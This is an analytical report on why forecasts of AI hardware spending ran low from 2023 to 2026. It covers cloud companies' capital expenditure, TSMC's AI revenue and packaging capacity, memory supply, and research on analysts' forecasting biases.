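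Microsoft also leases much of its infrastructure, and comparisons are misleading when one figure includes the leases and the other doesn't. In the quarter that ended in June 2024, capex was $19 billion including finance leases, but Microsoft paid only $13.9 billion in cash for property and equipment. For fiscal 2024, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gives capex of $44.5 billion, compared with $55.7 billion including leases. Someone who compared an accurate forecast of the lower figure with the higher one would wrongly conclude that spending had exceeded the forecast by 25%.

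A change in accounting can also make capex fall when investment hasn't. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A lease of a given length now covers less of a building's life, so more of the company's future leases will count as operating leases (ordinary rent), which capex excludes. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that this reduced Microsoft's expected capex for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what the company planned to build. Meta has also moved spending out of its capex. It owns 20% of a separate company that is building a $27 billion data center project in Louisiana, and will record its payments for using the site as operating expenses.

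Microsoft is also the exception to the pattern of rising plans. In early 2025, after slowing some construction and giving up leases on gigawatts of data center capacity, it told investors that capex would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. Its capex growth did slow in calendar 2025, to 56% from 83% the year before, but capex rose by more in dollars ($42 billion, compared with a $34 billion increase in 2024).

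### What analysts expected

Companies' guidance is weak evidence of what outsiders expected. The best summary of outside expectations is Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). At the start of both 2024 and 2025, consensus forecasts implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by roughly 20% that year, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times.

Goldman doesn't give the dollar forecasts behind these percentages, but adding 20% to the previous year's spending gives an approximation. By Vanguard's figures, spending was $154 billion in 2023, so the forecast for 2024 would have been about $185 billion. Actual spending was $241 billion.

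| Year | Series | 20% growth would give, $bn | Spending, $bn | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Vanguard | 185 | 241 | 1.30 |
| 2024 | Four companies | 186 | 251 | 1.35 |
| 2025 | Vanguard | 289 | 416 | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Four companies | 301 | 416 | 1.38 |

Goldman's group of companies may differ from Vanguard's, so these ratios are approximate. Goldman's percentages alone put the ratio above 1.25 (1.50 ÷ 1.20) in both years. It seems clear that analysts did no better in 2025 than in 2024, though they may not have done much worse. Vanguard's series suggests that they did, but using the four-company total instead, which is $10 billion higher for 2024, removes most of the difference.

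In early 2025, analysts underestimated Nvidia's data-center revenue for the coming fiscal year by only 3%, but capital expenditure at its main customers came in about 40% above what the consensus implied. The two errors need not match, because capital expenditure also covers buildings and other companies' chips.

Even analysts more optimistic than the consensus underestimated spending by a wide margin. Around the start of 2024, the consensus forecast for Alphabet's capex that year was about $36.5 billion, according to MediaPost. Dan Salmon of New Street Research expected $40.2 billion. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion, 31% more than Salmon's forecast. The same firm forecast $64.8 billion for Amazon, and actual spending was 29% higher, though the difference in how capex was defined could account for part of that gap.

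The consensus was still too low in August 2025, when Wall Street expected the four companies to spend $350 billion that year, according to Roth Capital Partners analysts cited by Nguyen and Bary. The companies spent $416 billion, 19% more, but that gap probably overstates the error. Roth's figures imply that the companies spent $235 billion in 2024, $16 billion less than Platformonomics counted, so they probably leave out some leases. Comparing growth rates instead (66% against an expected 49%) gives an error of about 11%, which is still large for an annual forecast made more than halfway through the year.

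### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Estimates of cloud companies' investment in 2026 rose throughout 2025. They come from several sources, which may cover different companies and treat leases differently, but the trend is too strong for these differences to matter much.

| Date | Expected 2026 capex, $bn | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 314 | Consensus, worked back from Barton |
| August 2025 | 402 | Consensus for the four companies, from Roth |
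| Autumn 2025, before third-quarter results | 465 | Consensus, from Goldman Sachs |
| December 2025 | 527 | Consensus, from Goldman Sachs |
| Early 2026 | over 640 | Four companies' guidance, from Platformonomics |
| July 2026 | 735–750 | Four companies' guidance, from Platformonomics |

The August 2025 estimate implied growth of only 15% in 2026, lower even than the 20% forecasts that had been far too low for the previous two years. Roth's analysts called the estimate conservative at the time. In December, analysts expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026. But in the second quarter of 2026, the four companies spent almost $172 billion, 77% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2023.

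The biggest jump came when the companies announced their own plans. On January 26, 2026, the consensus that Otto reported was almost $500 billion for the four companies and Apple. Less than two weeks later, guidance for the four without Apple had passed $630 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Axios (2026) used the midpoints of the ranges and put the hyperscalers' total at $610 billion. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, well above Wall Street's estimates.

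The credit research firm CreditSights had already set its investment forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta substantially above the consensus, but guidance from all three companies was higher still (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026). CreditSights raised its 2026 estimate for five companies, including Oracle, from about $620 billion in January to about $750 billion in February. By July, guidance for the same five was close to $800 billion (FactSet, 2026).

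The consensus forecast was still too low at the end of 2025. If the four companies spend what they planned in July, their spending will be about 1.4 times Goldman's December figure, similar to the ratio for 2025. Part of the increase reflects higher component prices, and Amazon gave the cost of memory as the reason for raising its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion. How spending is defined also matters more than before. FactSet's estimate of just over $690 billion for the five companies covers cash capex in fiscal 2026, while the figure near $800 billion covers the calendar year and includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

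Estimates for 2027 have risen even more. Analysts' consensus capex forecasts for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% across Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between the first forecasts and August 2026, according to Barron's in *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). The average revision over the past decade was 33%.

| Company | Increase in fiscal 2027 capex estimate |
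|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

Alphabet's estimate, for example, rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The 183% figure is a simple average, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon despite its far smaller budget. Without Oracle, the average is 163%, still about five times the usual revision. Every company in the group had its largest upward revision in at least ten years.

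These are revisions to estimates, and the companies have yet to do most of the spending. They could still fall short of their plans, as Meta's cuts in 2023 show. Over the decade, analysts raised their first estimates by 33% on average. Even a forecaster who had known this and raised the first fiscal 2027 estimates by a third would have been at less than half of the August 2026 consensus, which was 2.83 times the first estimates on average.

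Analysts now expect investment growth to end soon after 2027. Vanguard's chart shows the consensus forecast rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. Analysts had earlier expected sharp slowdowns in 2025 and 2026, but the first didn't happen, and by mid-2026 there was no sign of the second.

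## TSMC's rising AI outlook and how chip output expanded

Cloud companies could use their larger budgets to buy more leading AI chips only if TSMC expanded its output. TSMC has published forecasts of AI demand since 2023 and has had to raise them repeatedly, even though it has both the information and the incentive to forecast well. It learns about orders earlier than almost anyone and has to commit money to factories years ahead.

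### Forecasts of AI growth

C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave the first forecast on July 20, 2023, during the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). Processors for AI servers then made up about 6% of the company's revenue. Wei expected revenue from them to grow at close to 50% a year for five years and reach a share of the total in the low teens. Mark Liu, the chairman at the time, said TSMC had estimated demand by assuming what percentage of data-center processors would be AI processors, and hadn't yet fitted this model to actual data. Liu warned against extrapolating the "short-term frenzy" and said TSMC couldn't predict whether demand would continue or flatten out in 2024.

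AI chips reached a share of that size about four years early. In January 2025, Wei reported that AI accelerators had brought in close to a mid-teens percentage of 2024 revenue, after more than tripling in a year. TSMC had changed its definition since 2023. According to On Energy's *TSMC's AI Accelerator Revenue Set to Skyrocket*, it now counted GPUs (the type of accelerator Nvidia sells), custom AI chips and high-bandwidth memory controllers, but no longer general-purpose processors (CPUs). TSMC presumably used the same definition for both years when it calculated the tripling, so the change can't explain much of the increase.

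In the same call, Wei forecast that AI revenue would grow at an annual rate approaching the mid-40s in percent for five years, starting from 2024. He also expected AI revenue to double in 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In October 2025, he described the growth rate as "a little bit better than that", according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. On January 15, 2026, he raised the forecast to the mid-to-high 50s in percent for 2024 to 2029 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

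TSMC's second forecast was a large upgrade, even though it lowered the growth rate from 50% a year to the mid-40s, because it started from a much higher base. If AI revenue in 2023 is set to 1, the first forecast gives 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or 7.6, for 2028. Revenue actually reached about 3 in 2024, and growth of 45% a year from there gives 3 × 1.45<sup>4</sup>, or 13.3, for 2028.

| Forecast | Annual growth assumed here | AI revenue in 2024 (2023 = 1) | AI revenue in 2028 (2023 = 1) |
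|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 50% | 1.5 (forecast) | 7.6 |
| January 2025 | 45% | 3 (actual) | 13.3 |
| January 2026 | 57% | 3 (actual) | 18.2 |

The January 2025 forecast for 2028 was therefore about 75% above the 2023 forecast, and the January 2026 forecast was 2.4 times the 2023 one. These figures are rough because TSMC used a different definition in 2023 and gives its growth rates in words. For example, 57% is an interpretation of "mid-to-high fifties".

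A five-year average also does not show when the growth is expected. If AI revenue had doubled in 2025, growth of only 34% a year from 2026 to 2029 would have met the mid-40s percent forecast. TSMC was in effect predicting a sharp slowdown after 2025, much as analysts did for cloud companies' capex.

AI revenue probably didn't double in 2025. TSMC's total revenue rose 35.9% to $122 billion, and the share from AI accelerators went from close to the mid-teens to the high teens. With shares of 14.5% and 18%, AI revenue grew by about 69%:

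1.359 × 18 ÷ 14.5 ≈ 1.69

AI revenue would have needed a share of about 21% to double. Growth of 69% also fits Nvidia's data-center revenue, which rose 68% over nearly the same twelve months. Because the shares are vague, actual growth could have been as low as 55% or, at a stretch, close to 100%. Still, TSMC's one-year forecast for AI revenue seems to have been too high, even though its customers' customers spent far more that year than analysts had expected.

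After that first year, meeting the January 2026 forecast would take growth of about 54% a year from 2026 to 2029, compared with the 34% implied a year earlier, a larger change than in the headline rates. In July 2026, Wei declined to update the forecast because it kept rising. By October, he thought growth through 2029 "probably will be higher" than the January forecast, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). The forecast still excludes server CPUs, which have become a larger source of demand as companies deploy AI agents.

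### Guidance for the whole company

Nobody can check forecasts for 2028 and 2029 yet. TSMC also gives guidance for each year's total revenue, which is easier to check but includes sales of chips for phones, cars and other products.

| Year | Guidance for growth in dollar revenue (month given) | Outcome | Forecast ratio, first figure listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Low-to-mid single-digit decline (Apr), about −10% (Jul) | −8.7% | 0.94 |
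| 2024 | About 23% (Jan), close to 30% (Oct) | 30% | 1.06 |
| 2025 | Close to mid-20s (Jan), about 30% (Jul), close to mid-30s (Oct) | 35.9% | 1.09 |
| 2026 | Close to 30% (Jan), over 30% (Apr), slightly above 40% (Jul), about 44% (Oct) | – | 1.11 if the October figure holds |

The ratio compares total revenue rather than growth rates, and uses −3%, 23%, 25% and 30% as the first figures. The first 2024 figure comes from Stock Market Nerd's *Taiwan Semi Q4 2024 Earnings Review*. SemiWiki gives the 2024 outcome and the first guidance for 2025, and VectorShift gives the October 2025 increase. For 2026, S&P Global (2026) reports the April and July figures, and 张 reports the October figure in *台积电法说会*.

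The 2023 cuts came in the middle of the AI boom. In July, two months after Nvidia's unusually high forecast, TSMC lowered its 2023 revenue guidance to a decline of about 10%. Wei blamed a weaker world economy, a slow recovery in China and customers who were still running down their stocks of chips. He agreed with an analyst that almost every application other than AI would be weak in the second half of the year. AI made up only 6% of revenue, too little to offset the weakness elsewhere, so the boom wasn't visible in TSMC's total revenue in mid-2023.

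TSMC's ratios since then are small compared with those for cloud capex, and they don't measure surprises in AI alone. TSMC's first guidance for 2025 implied growth of about 25%, or revenue of about $112 billion, and the company beat that by roughly $10 billion. If revenue from AI accelerators fell short of doubling, products outside TSMC's definition of AI accelerators must have contributed more than the whole $10 billion. Some of these products depend on AI spending too. Wei pointed out in January 2026 that the networking chips that connect AI servers count as "non-AI" but grow with them. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, a broad category that includes accelerators, CPUs and networking chips, rose 48% in 2025, while smartphone revenue rose 11%.

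### Where the extra chips came from

TSMC's AI revenue more than tripled in 2024, the year its AI output grew fastest, even though its capex fell slightly. The company spent $101 billion on capex from 2023 to 2025, including $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, which leaves $30.3 billion for 2023.

This was possible because TSMC already had most of the factories it needed. It makes the leading AI processors with its most advanced processes, which it names after a nominal size in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Processes of 7 nanometers and below brought in 53% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2023. AI processors were about 6% of total revenue, so they made up only around a ninth of this advanced output by value. Chips for phones and PCs made up much of the rest, and weak demand for both had left some production lines partly idle, as Counterpoint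 Research noted at the time.

TSMC made Nvidia's H100 with the same 5-nanometer family of processes as many phone and PC processors from those years. It could therefore make more H100 wafers on existing lines, first by using idle time and then by shifting capacity away from other products. In July 2023, when an analyst asked about shortages, TSMC CEO C.C. Wei said wafer production was not a problem.

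The shortage was in CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processors to their memory, and TSMC couldn't fully meet its customers' demand for it. The company planned to double capacity in 2024 from the 2023 level, and Wei expected the shortage to ease toward the end of that year.

Packaging capacity is quicker to add than wafer capacity because the wiring that connects the chips is far coarser than the circuits inside them, so making it doesn't require the most advanced lithography machines. Packaging capacity also costs much less. Advanced packaging used to take less than 10% of TSMC's capex, and even in 2025 it shared 10–20% of the budget with testing, mask-making and other items. TSMC's first Arizona wafer factory took about three and a half years to get from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC usually builds faster in Taiwan,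 but a new wafer factory still takes years there.

Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, according to Wendell Huang, the company's chief financial officer. Because total revenue also grew, packaging revenue rose by roughly 70%, close to the estimated growth in AI accelerators.

HBM was the other limit. It is made from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, so memory makers can expand HBM output by shifting production from ordinary DRAM. They need extra equipment for stacking and testing, but they don't have to wait for a new factory. In 2023, they had capacity to shift because the memory industry was in a slump.

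The switch reduced the supply of ordinary memory, as Bajarin explains in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (2026), the research firm Creative Strategies' review of old forecasts. AI servers also needed more ordinary memory and storage around each accelerator. A public forecast from late 2023 put 2024 memory sales at about $130 billion, but actual sales were $165 billion, 27% higher. A 2024 forecast had sales of the two main memory types leveling off at $214 billion in 2026 and 2027, while Creative Strategies now estimates $550–570 billion for 2026. Much of that gap reflects higher prices, so it is poor evidence of how many more memory chips the industry made.

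Customers made expansion less risky for their suppliers by committing money in advance. Nvidia reported outstanding commitments for inventory and manufacturing capacity of $16.1 billion in January 2024 and $30.8 billion a year later. It had also prepaid about $5 billion under supply agreements by January 2024. A firm purchase commitment leaves the customer with much of the loss if demand disappears, and a prepayment gives the supplier cash before delivery. These arrangements don't increase output by themselves, but they give suppliers less reason to delay expansion until they see whether a boom lasts.

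### CoWoS capacity against the forecasts

Outside forecasters seem to have been furthest off on packaging. Bajarin quotes an August 2023 forecast that put the whole industry's CoWoS capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month, rising to 20,000–25,000 in the second half of 2024 and 25,000–30,000 in 2025. By January 2025, another forecast put TSMC's capacity alone at more than 80,000 wafers a month in the last quarter of that year, 2.7 to 3.2 times the earlier figure for 2025.

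The August 2023 forecast allowed for a rapid expansion in 2024, roughly in line with what TSMC had announced a month earlier. It projected that growth would then slow to about 20–25% in 2025, because CoWoS seemed unlikely to remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. Its main error was the assumption that one round of expansion would be enough.

The two forecasts aren't quite comparable, because the August 2023 forecast covers 2025 as a whole and the 80,000 is for the last quarter only. With capacity growing at 80% a year, it would be about 25% higher in the last quarter than at mid-year. Adjusting for this lowers the 80,000 to about 64,000, which is still 2.1 to 2.6 times the August 2023 forecast.

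TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers, so neither number can be checked against an official figure. When an analyst asked in 2023, Wei refused to give an exact number. At its 2026 technology symposium, the company said that capacity was on course to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Steady growth at 80% would have turned 15,000 wafers a month in August 2023 into about 59,000 by the end of 2025. Growth was surely uneven, so this is only a plausibility check. It suggests that actual capacity was at least about twice the 2023 forecast, but it can't confirm that TSMC reached 80,000.

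TSMC also expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year. If that is right, wafers and packaging have been expanding at nearly the same pace. They have to over any long period, because a processor is of little use until TSMC has packaged it with memory.

Each CoWoS wafer now holds fewer accelerators because the packages have become larger. The largest package in mass production covers 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC plans a package for 2028 that covers 14 times the single-exposure area and has room for 20 stacks of HBM. The number of accelerators therefore grows more slowly than wafer capacity, though each larger package also contains more computing power.

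### Little spare capacity in 2026

By January 2026, the shortage had spread to wafers. Wei described capacity as very tight. TSMC was converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips and moving work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines to increase output. Cloud companies had told Wei that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he needn't worry about the power supply for their data centers, which they had begun planning five or six years earlier. Companies that want more chips have a reason to tell their supplier this, and long waits for grid connections cast doubt on their reassurance about power. Still, they probably wouldn't have pressed TSMC for more wafers if it had plenty to spare.

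Packaging was also still in short supply well over a year after Wei had expected the shortage to ease. During the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing technology, Intel's EMIB-T, because it would meet some of the packaging demand and let TSMC sell more wafers.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but in 2026 it was adding three factories for its 3-nanometer process, which had been in volume production since before mid-2023. 张 reported that TSMC announced another in Tainan in October. It was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX. According to 郑 in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026), Wei said the gap between demand and supply was still large and that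 he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

Most of the remaining spare capacity is in older processes, which can't make leading AI processors. Wei described demand there for many ordinary products as "not that strong". Memory makers also have little spare capacity, since Bajarin describes a broad shortage of ordinary memory as well as HBM.

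TSMC's output kept exceeding its guidance in 2026. Its forecast for the year's growth rose from close to 30% to about 44%, a larger increase than in 2025, even though it had more room to expand at the start of that year. Higher prices don't seem to explain the increase, at least through June, because S&P Global found that average wafer prices in the second quarter were below analysts' expectations. More of it probably came from factories that were already under way. TSMC's new 2-nanometer process rose from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third. Getting more wafers out of existing equipment also helped.

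AI can also still take capacity from other products. Phone chips fell from 33% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2023 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026, but phone revenue rose from about $5 billion to almost $10 billion. TSMC's growth has so far allowed AI to expand without shrinking the phone business. If expensive memory reduces phone sales, as TSMC fears for cheaper models, the drop could free some advanced wafers for AI.

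TSMC's own forecasts show why this can't go on for long. AI accelerators brought in about 14.5% of revenue in 2024. If they grow by 57% a year through 2029 while total revenue grows by 25%, as TSMC forecast in January 2026, their share will reach about 45%:

14.5% × (1.57 ÷ 1.25)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 45%

When AI chips made up about a ninth of advanced output, tripling their production required only fairly small cuts to other chips. AI now accounts for nearly half of TSMC's revenue, so its chip production can't triple again without many new factories. Surprises of 10% within a year are still possible when production lines are full, as 2026 shows, but a repeat of 2024 would be much harder.

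### Whether TSMC was too cautious

The shortage has led to complaints that TSMC invested too little. On the July 2026 call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that a long period of undersupply wasn't good for a company so far ahead of its competitors, and Sunny Lin of UBS said it was essential for TSMC to show more determination to expand. The spending figures support this criticism. The four largest cloud companies increased their combined capex by about 62% in 2024, while TSMC's fell by 2%. TSMC's capex also dropped from about 44% of revenue in 2023 to 34% in 2025. Factories take years to build, so flat spending in 2023 and 2024 probably helped cause the wafer shortage in 2026.

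TSMC planned much of this restraint. In July 2023, Huang expected capex to start falling relative to revenue over the next several years. TSMC set a 2023 capex range of $32–36 billion, later pointed investors to the lower end, and spent slightly less than that. In October 2025, it kept its 2025 capex ceiling at $42 billion and promised to plan prudently for 2026, according to RTÉ's *TSMC expects AI megatrend to strengthen, as profit blows past forecasts*. Wei acknowledged this habit to analysts in January 2026, saying "we used to be conservative, you know that".

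Wei's main defense is that a mistake would be very expensive. When asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous" too. TSMC was about to invest $52–56 billion, and he said doing so carelessly would be a disaster. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies how AI helped their businesses, and had checked their finances. Each new generation of factories also costs more for the same number of wafers, which makes overbuilding more expensive.

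TSMC says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years, so it has to estimate demand well before its customers know how many chips they will sell. If the boom ends in the meantime, customers can order less, but TSMC will be left with unused capacity.

TSMC also has reason to doubt its customers' demand forecasts. Wei believes that each customer is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three chip designers each plan to win half of the same market, their forecasts add up to 150% of demand, even if each one is sincere. Liu and Wei faced the same problem in 2023, when an analyst suggested that customers in an arms race were booking capacity very aggressively.

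TSMC also tries to avoid making chips that end up in storage. In July 2026, Wei said the company was checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers. By October, it was sending its own staff to inspect construction and power supplies at American sites, and the reports were good.

These are sound reasons for a manufacturer to discount what it hears, but TSMC discounted it too much. Building many more factories in mid-2023 would have been a gamble, because its revenue was falling, AI was 6% of its business, and it expected that share to reach only the low teens by 2028. Its restraint is harder to defend in 2024, when AI revenue tripled and capex still didn't rise, although TSMC increased it by 37% the following year.

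TSMC and its customers also have different interests. TSMC bears most of the loss if it builds too much capacity, but if it builds too little, its customers lose sales and have few alternatives, since Wei estimates that moving a product to another manufacturer takes about five years. TSMC's gross margin rose from 54.1% in the second quarter of 2023 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so the shortage has hardly hurt its profits. Its caution may well have been sensible for the company and still left the AI industry with too few chips. Customers who were sure of their forecasts could have reduced the shortage by paying for more capacity in advance.

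TSMC's latest expansion plans are much larger. In July 2026, it raised its capex budget for the year to $60–64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected, and announced another $100 billion for Arizona. By October, it had almost 20 factories under construction. The average forecast for its 2027 capex was $75 billion, and UBS expected $90 billion. But while in July TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, it now says equipment is in short supply. The extra Tainan factory also won't begin volume production until the first half of 2028.

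## Why the forecasts were too low

TSMC has a reason to guess low, because it pays for the empty factories if demand falls short. Financial analysts don't bear that cost, and they aren't generally cautious. *Experts' earning forecasts*, which analyzed profit forecasts for American, European and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004, found that analysts were too optimistic on average. Something about AI hardware, or about forecasting in a boom, must therefore explain why their forecasts were too low this time.

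### Following the company and revising too little

Analysts put a lot of weight on what companies tell them. *Analysts' Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts* (Feng and McVay, 2010) covers 4,985 cases of quarterly profit guidance from 1,708 companies between 1994 and 2005. Analysts typically moved their own forecasts 50–80% of the way toward the guidance. They moved further when the company was about to sell shares and their bank might earn fees from the sale, which made their forecasts less accurate.

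Analysts set their estimates for Nvidia slightly above the company's guidance, so the final consensus was usually only a few percent too low. But reliance on guidance doesn't explain why their estimates for the July 2023 quarter were so low before Nvidia issued its guidance.

Analysts also revised their estimates of cloud companies' spending mostly when the companies announced something, but those revisions could be large. According to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, the consensus for hyperscaler capex in 2026 rose by $127 billion, or almost a quarter, to $667 billion in a single earnings season.

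Forecasters can raise their estimates by a large amount and still not raise them enough. In *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2019) propose that forecasters give too much weight to their earlier beliefs. A forecaster whose estimate is 100 might learn something that justifies 200, move only to 150, and be surprised again by the next result. They found that analysts' forecasts were on average too pessimistic about the future profits of highly profitable firms, a description that fits Nvidia well. In an earlier version of the work, *Sticky Expectations and Stock Market Anomalies*, Thesmar, Bouchaud and colleagues (2016) found that this tendency was stronger among analysts who covered more industries, and took this as a sign of limited attention. Inattention is an unlikely explanation in Nvidia's case, because by 2024 it was one of the most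 closely watched companies in the world.

A bigger difficulty is that analysts usually overreact to very large news. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) compared 63,601 forecasts of annual company sales with the results. Sales tended to beat the new forecast after an ordinary upward revision, which means analysts had revised too little, but they tended to fall short after an exceptionally large one. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) cites an older finding by Easterwood and Nutt that analysts overreact to good news and underreact to bad news.

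The 2023 forecast revisions for Nvidia were surely in the exceptional group, yet its data-center revenue for fiscal 2025 was still 23% above the February 2024 consensus. Forecasts were therefore revised too slowly, but a forecaster who had read this research in mid-2023 would have had good reason to expect revenue to fall short of them.

### Trouble with compound growth

People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they rely on intuition. In a study described in Bet On It's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, around 90% of participants underestimated the total growth produced by 5% a year over 25 years, which is 238.64%. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found a much smaller bias in participants given doubling times than in those given growth rates.

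Spreadsheets may help analysts less than it seems, because *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that people also overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth with a spreadsheet. But these experiments involved multiplying out a known growth rate, which professional forecasters of AI hardware seem to have done correctly. They chose growth rates that were too low. For example, analysts expected cloud capex to grow 20% in both 2024 and 2025, and one-year forecasts like these involve hardly any compounding.

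The August 2025 forecasts are a better test of exponential growth bias. According to Roth figures published by Morningstar, the four largest cloud companies' capex rose by $81 billion in 2024, and analysts expected it to rise by another $115 billion in 2025. For 2026, they expected an increase of only $50 billion, made up of $7 billion at Microsoft, $9 billion each at Google and Amazon, and $25 billion at Meta. A forecaster who assumed linear growth would have added another $115 billion and predicted $465 billion for 2026, which would still have been far too low but closer than the consensus of $402 billion. Exponential growth bias doesn't predict the sharp slowdown that analysts were forecasting.

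### Expecting the boom to end

Forecasters had good reasons to expect a slowdown. The chip industry is known for shortages that turn into gluts, and Nvidia had just been through such a cycle when ChatGPT appeared. Bajarin found that memory-market forecasters had likewise treated the growth of 2024 as a cyclical recovery that would level off once prices returned to normal.

Forecasts for cloud capex show the same pattern. In late 2025, when spending was 75% above the previous year's level, analysts expected growth to drop to 49% in the next quarter, according to Goldman Sachs. They seem to have accepted that a boom was under way but expected it to fade soon. This explanation fits the record better than slow revision or trouble with compounding, though the numbers alone aren't enough to determine whether analysts specifically feared a glut or generally believed that fast growth never lasts.

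That general belief is usually right. In the model that Larsen-Hallock and colleagues use to explain their results, extreme sales growth mostly comes from temporary shocks, so a rational forecaster expects a larger share of it to reverse than of ordinary growth. Analysts usually allow too little for this reversal, but with AI hardware they allowed too much. The same allowance would have made their forecasts for most other companies more accurate.

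Research on investors offers a related reason to discount very big news. *Huge If True* (Graeber, Roth and colleagues, 2026) assumes that investors must multiply a profit surprise by an unknown number to estimate the change in a company's value. If a surprise is enormous, a normal multiplier would imply an absurd change in value, so investors conclude that the multiplier is small. The researchers asked almost 900 American stock traders to forecast how share prices would react to profit announcements, and gave about half of them extra text to read and only 40 seconds to answer. The rushed group reacted about a quarter less to surprises overall, but about a quarter more to small ones. Data on nearly 250,000 real announcements showed a similar pattern for companies that are hard to value.

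Analysts' revisions are not share prices, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests how a sensible person could have read Nvidia's May 2023 guidance. An extra $4 billion in one quarter might have been the start of a trend, or it might have come from customers rushing to place orders that they would otherwise have spread over two years. Graeber and colleagues found no sign that investors were systematically wrong to discount large surprises, but analysts discounted this one far too heavily.

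### Models that left out use

In his July 2026 retrospective, Bajarin says early forecasts were too low because they counted the chips needed to train AI models but missed most of the demand from running them, known as inference. A March 2023 forecast assumed that developers would build 40 to 60 large models over the next one to two years, adding $10–15 billion to demand for GPUs, or about $250 million of chips per model. This is a reasonable way to estimate training demand, but it leaves out how many people will use a model and how much computing each use will take.

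A more ambitious model from June 2023 projected that the market for AI computing chips would grow from about $43 billion in 2023 to $125 billion in 2027, or about 31% a year. Nvidia's data-center revenue alone was $75.2 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, which was 60% of the model's projection for the whole market in all of 2027.

Nvidia's figure covers a broader category than the forecast because it includes complete systems and networking. Subtracting the usual 15–20% for networking leaves $60–64 billion, still about half of the old forecast. Creative Strategies, Bajarin's firm, now expects the 2027 market to exceed $700 billion. That comparison is weaker because the new number is a forecast rather than an outcome, as Bajarin points out, and it could be wrong too.

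Forecasters seem to have underestimated spending on training as well as inference. AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, puts the market for data-center AI accelerators at about $200 billion in 2025. *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (Burke, 2026) reports AMD's estimate that 2026 is the first year in which the world uses more AI computing power for inference than for training, so training took at least half in 2025. If spending divided in the same way, training chips alone cost about $100 billion that year, while the June 2023 model implies a total market of about $73 billion, though the two definitions of the market may not match. Underestimating inference could account for most of the gap in 2025, but it probably explains less of the surprises in 2023 and 2024, when training's share was at least as large.

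Bajarin also describes a forecast that was too high. Chief technology officers in one survey expected nearly universal use of AI by the end of 2024, but later surveys of chief information officers found that 30% had it in production that year and 39% in 2025. Forecasters therefore expected companies to adopt AI faster than they did, but still expected too little hardware. This suggests that they underestimated how much computing each use would require. Bajarin particularly blames the failure to foresee AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps.

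### AMD's changing estimates

AMD's 2023 estimates of the accelerator market were too low, even though the company sells accelerators, talks to the largest buyers and benefits if investors believe the market will be huge.

| Date of estimate | Market size given, $bn | Annual growth | Implied for 2025, $bn | Implied for 2027, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 30 in 2023, 150 in 2027 | 50% | 68 | 150 |
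| December 2023 | 45 in 2023, over 400 in 2027 | 70% | 130 | 400 |
| June 2025 | 500 in 2028 | 60% | 122 | 313 |
| July 2026 | about 200 in 2025, about 1,400 in 2030 | about 48% | 200 | 436 |

The 2023 figures come from Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*. The growth rate behind the $500 billion figure comes from *AMD's CEO Lisa Su Believes AI Data Center Accelerator Market Will Scale*, by Zuhair. The last two columns assume steady growth, which AMD didn't promise.

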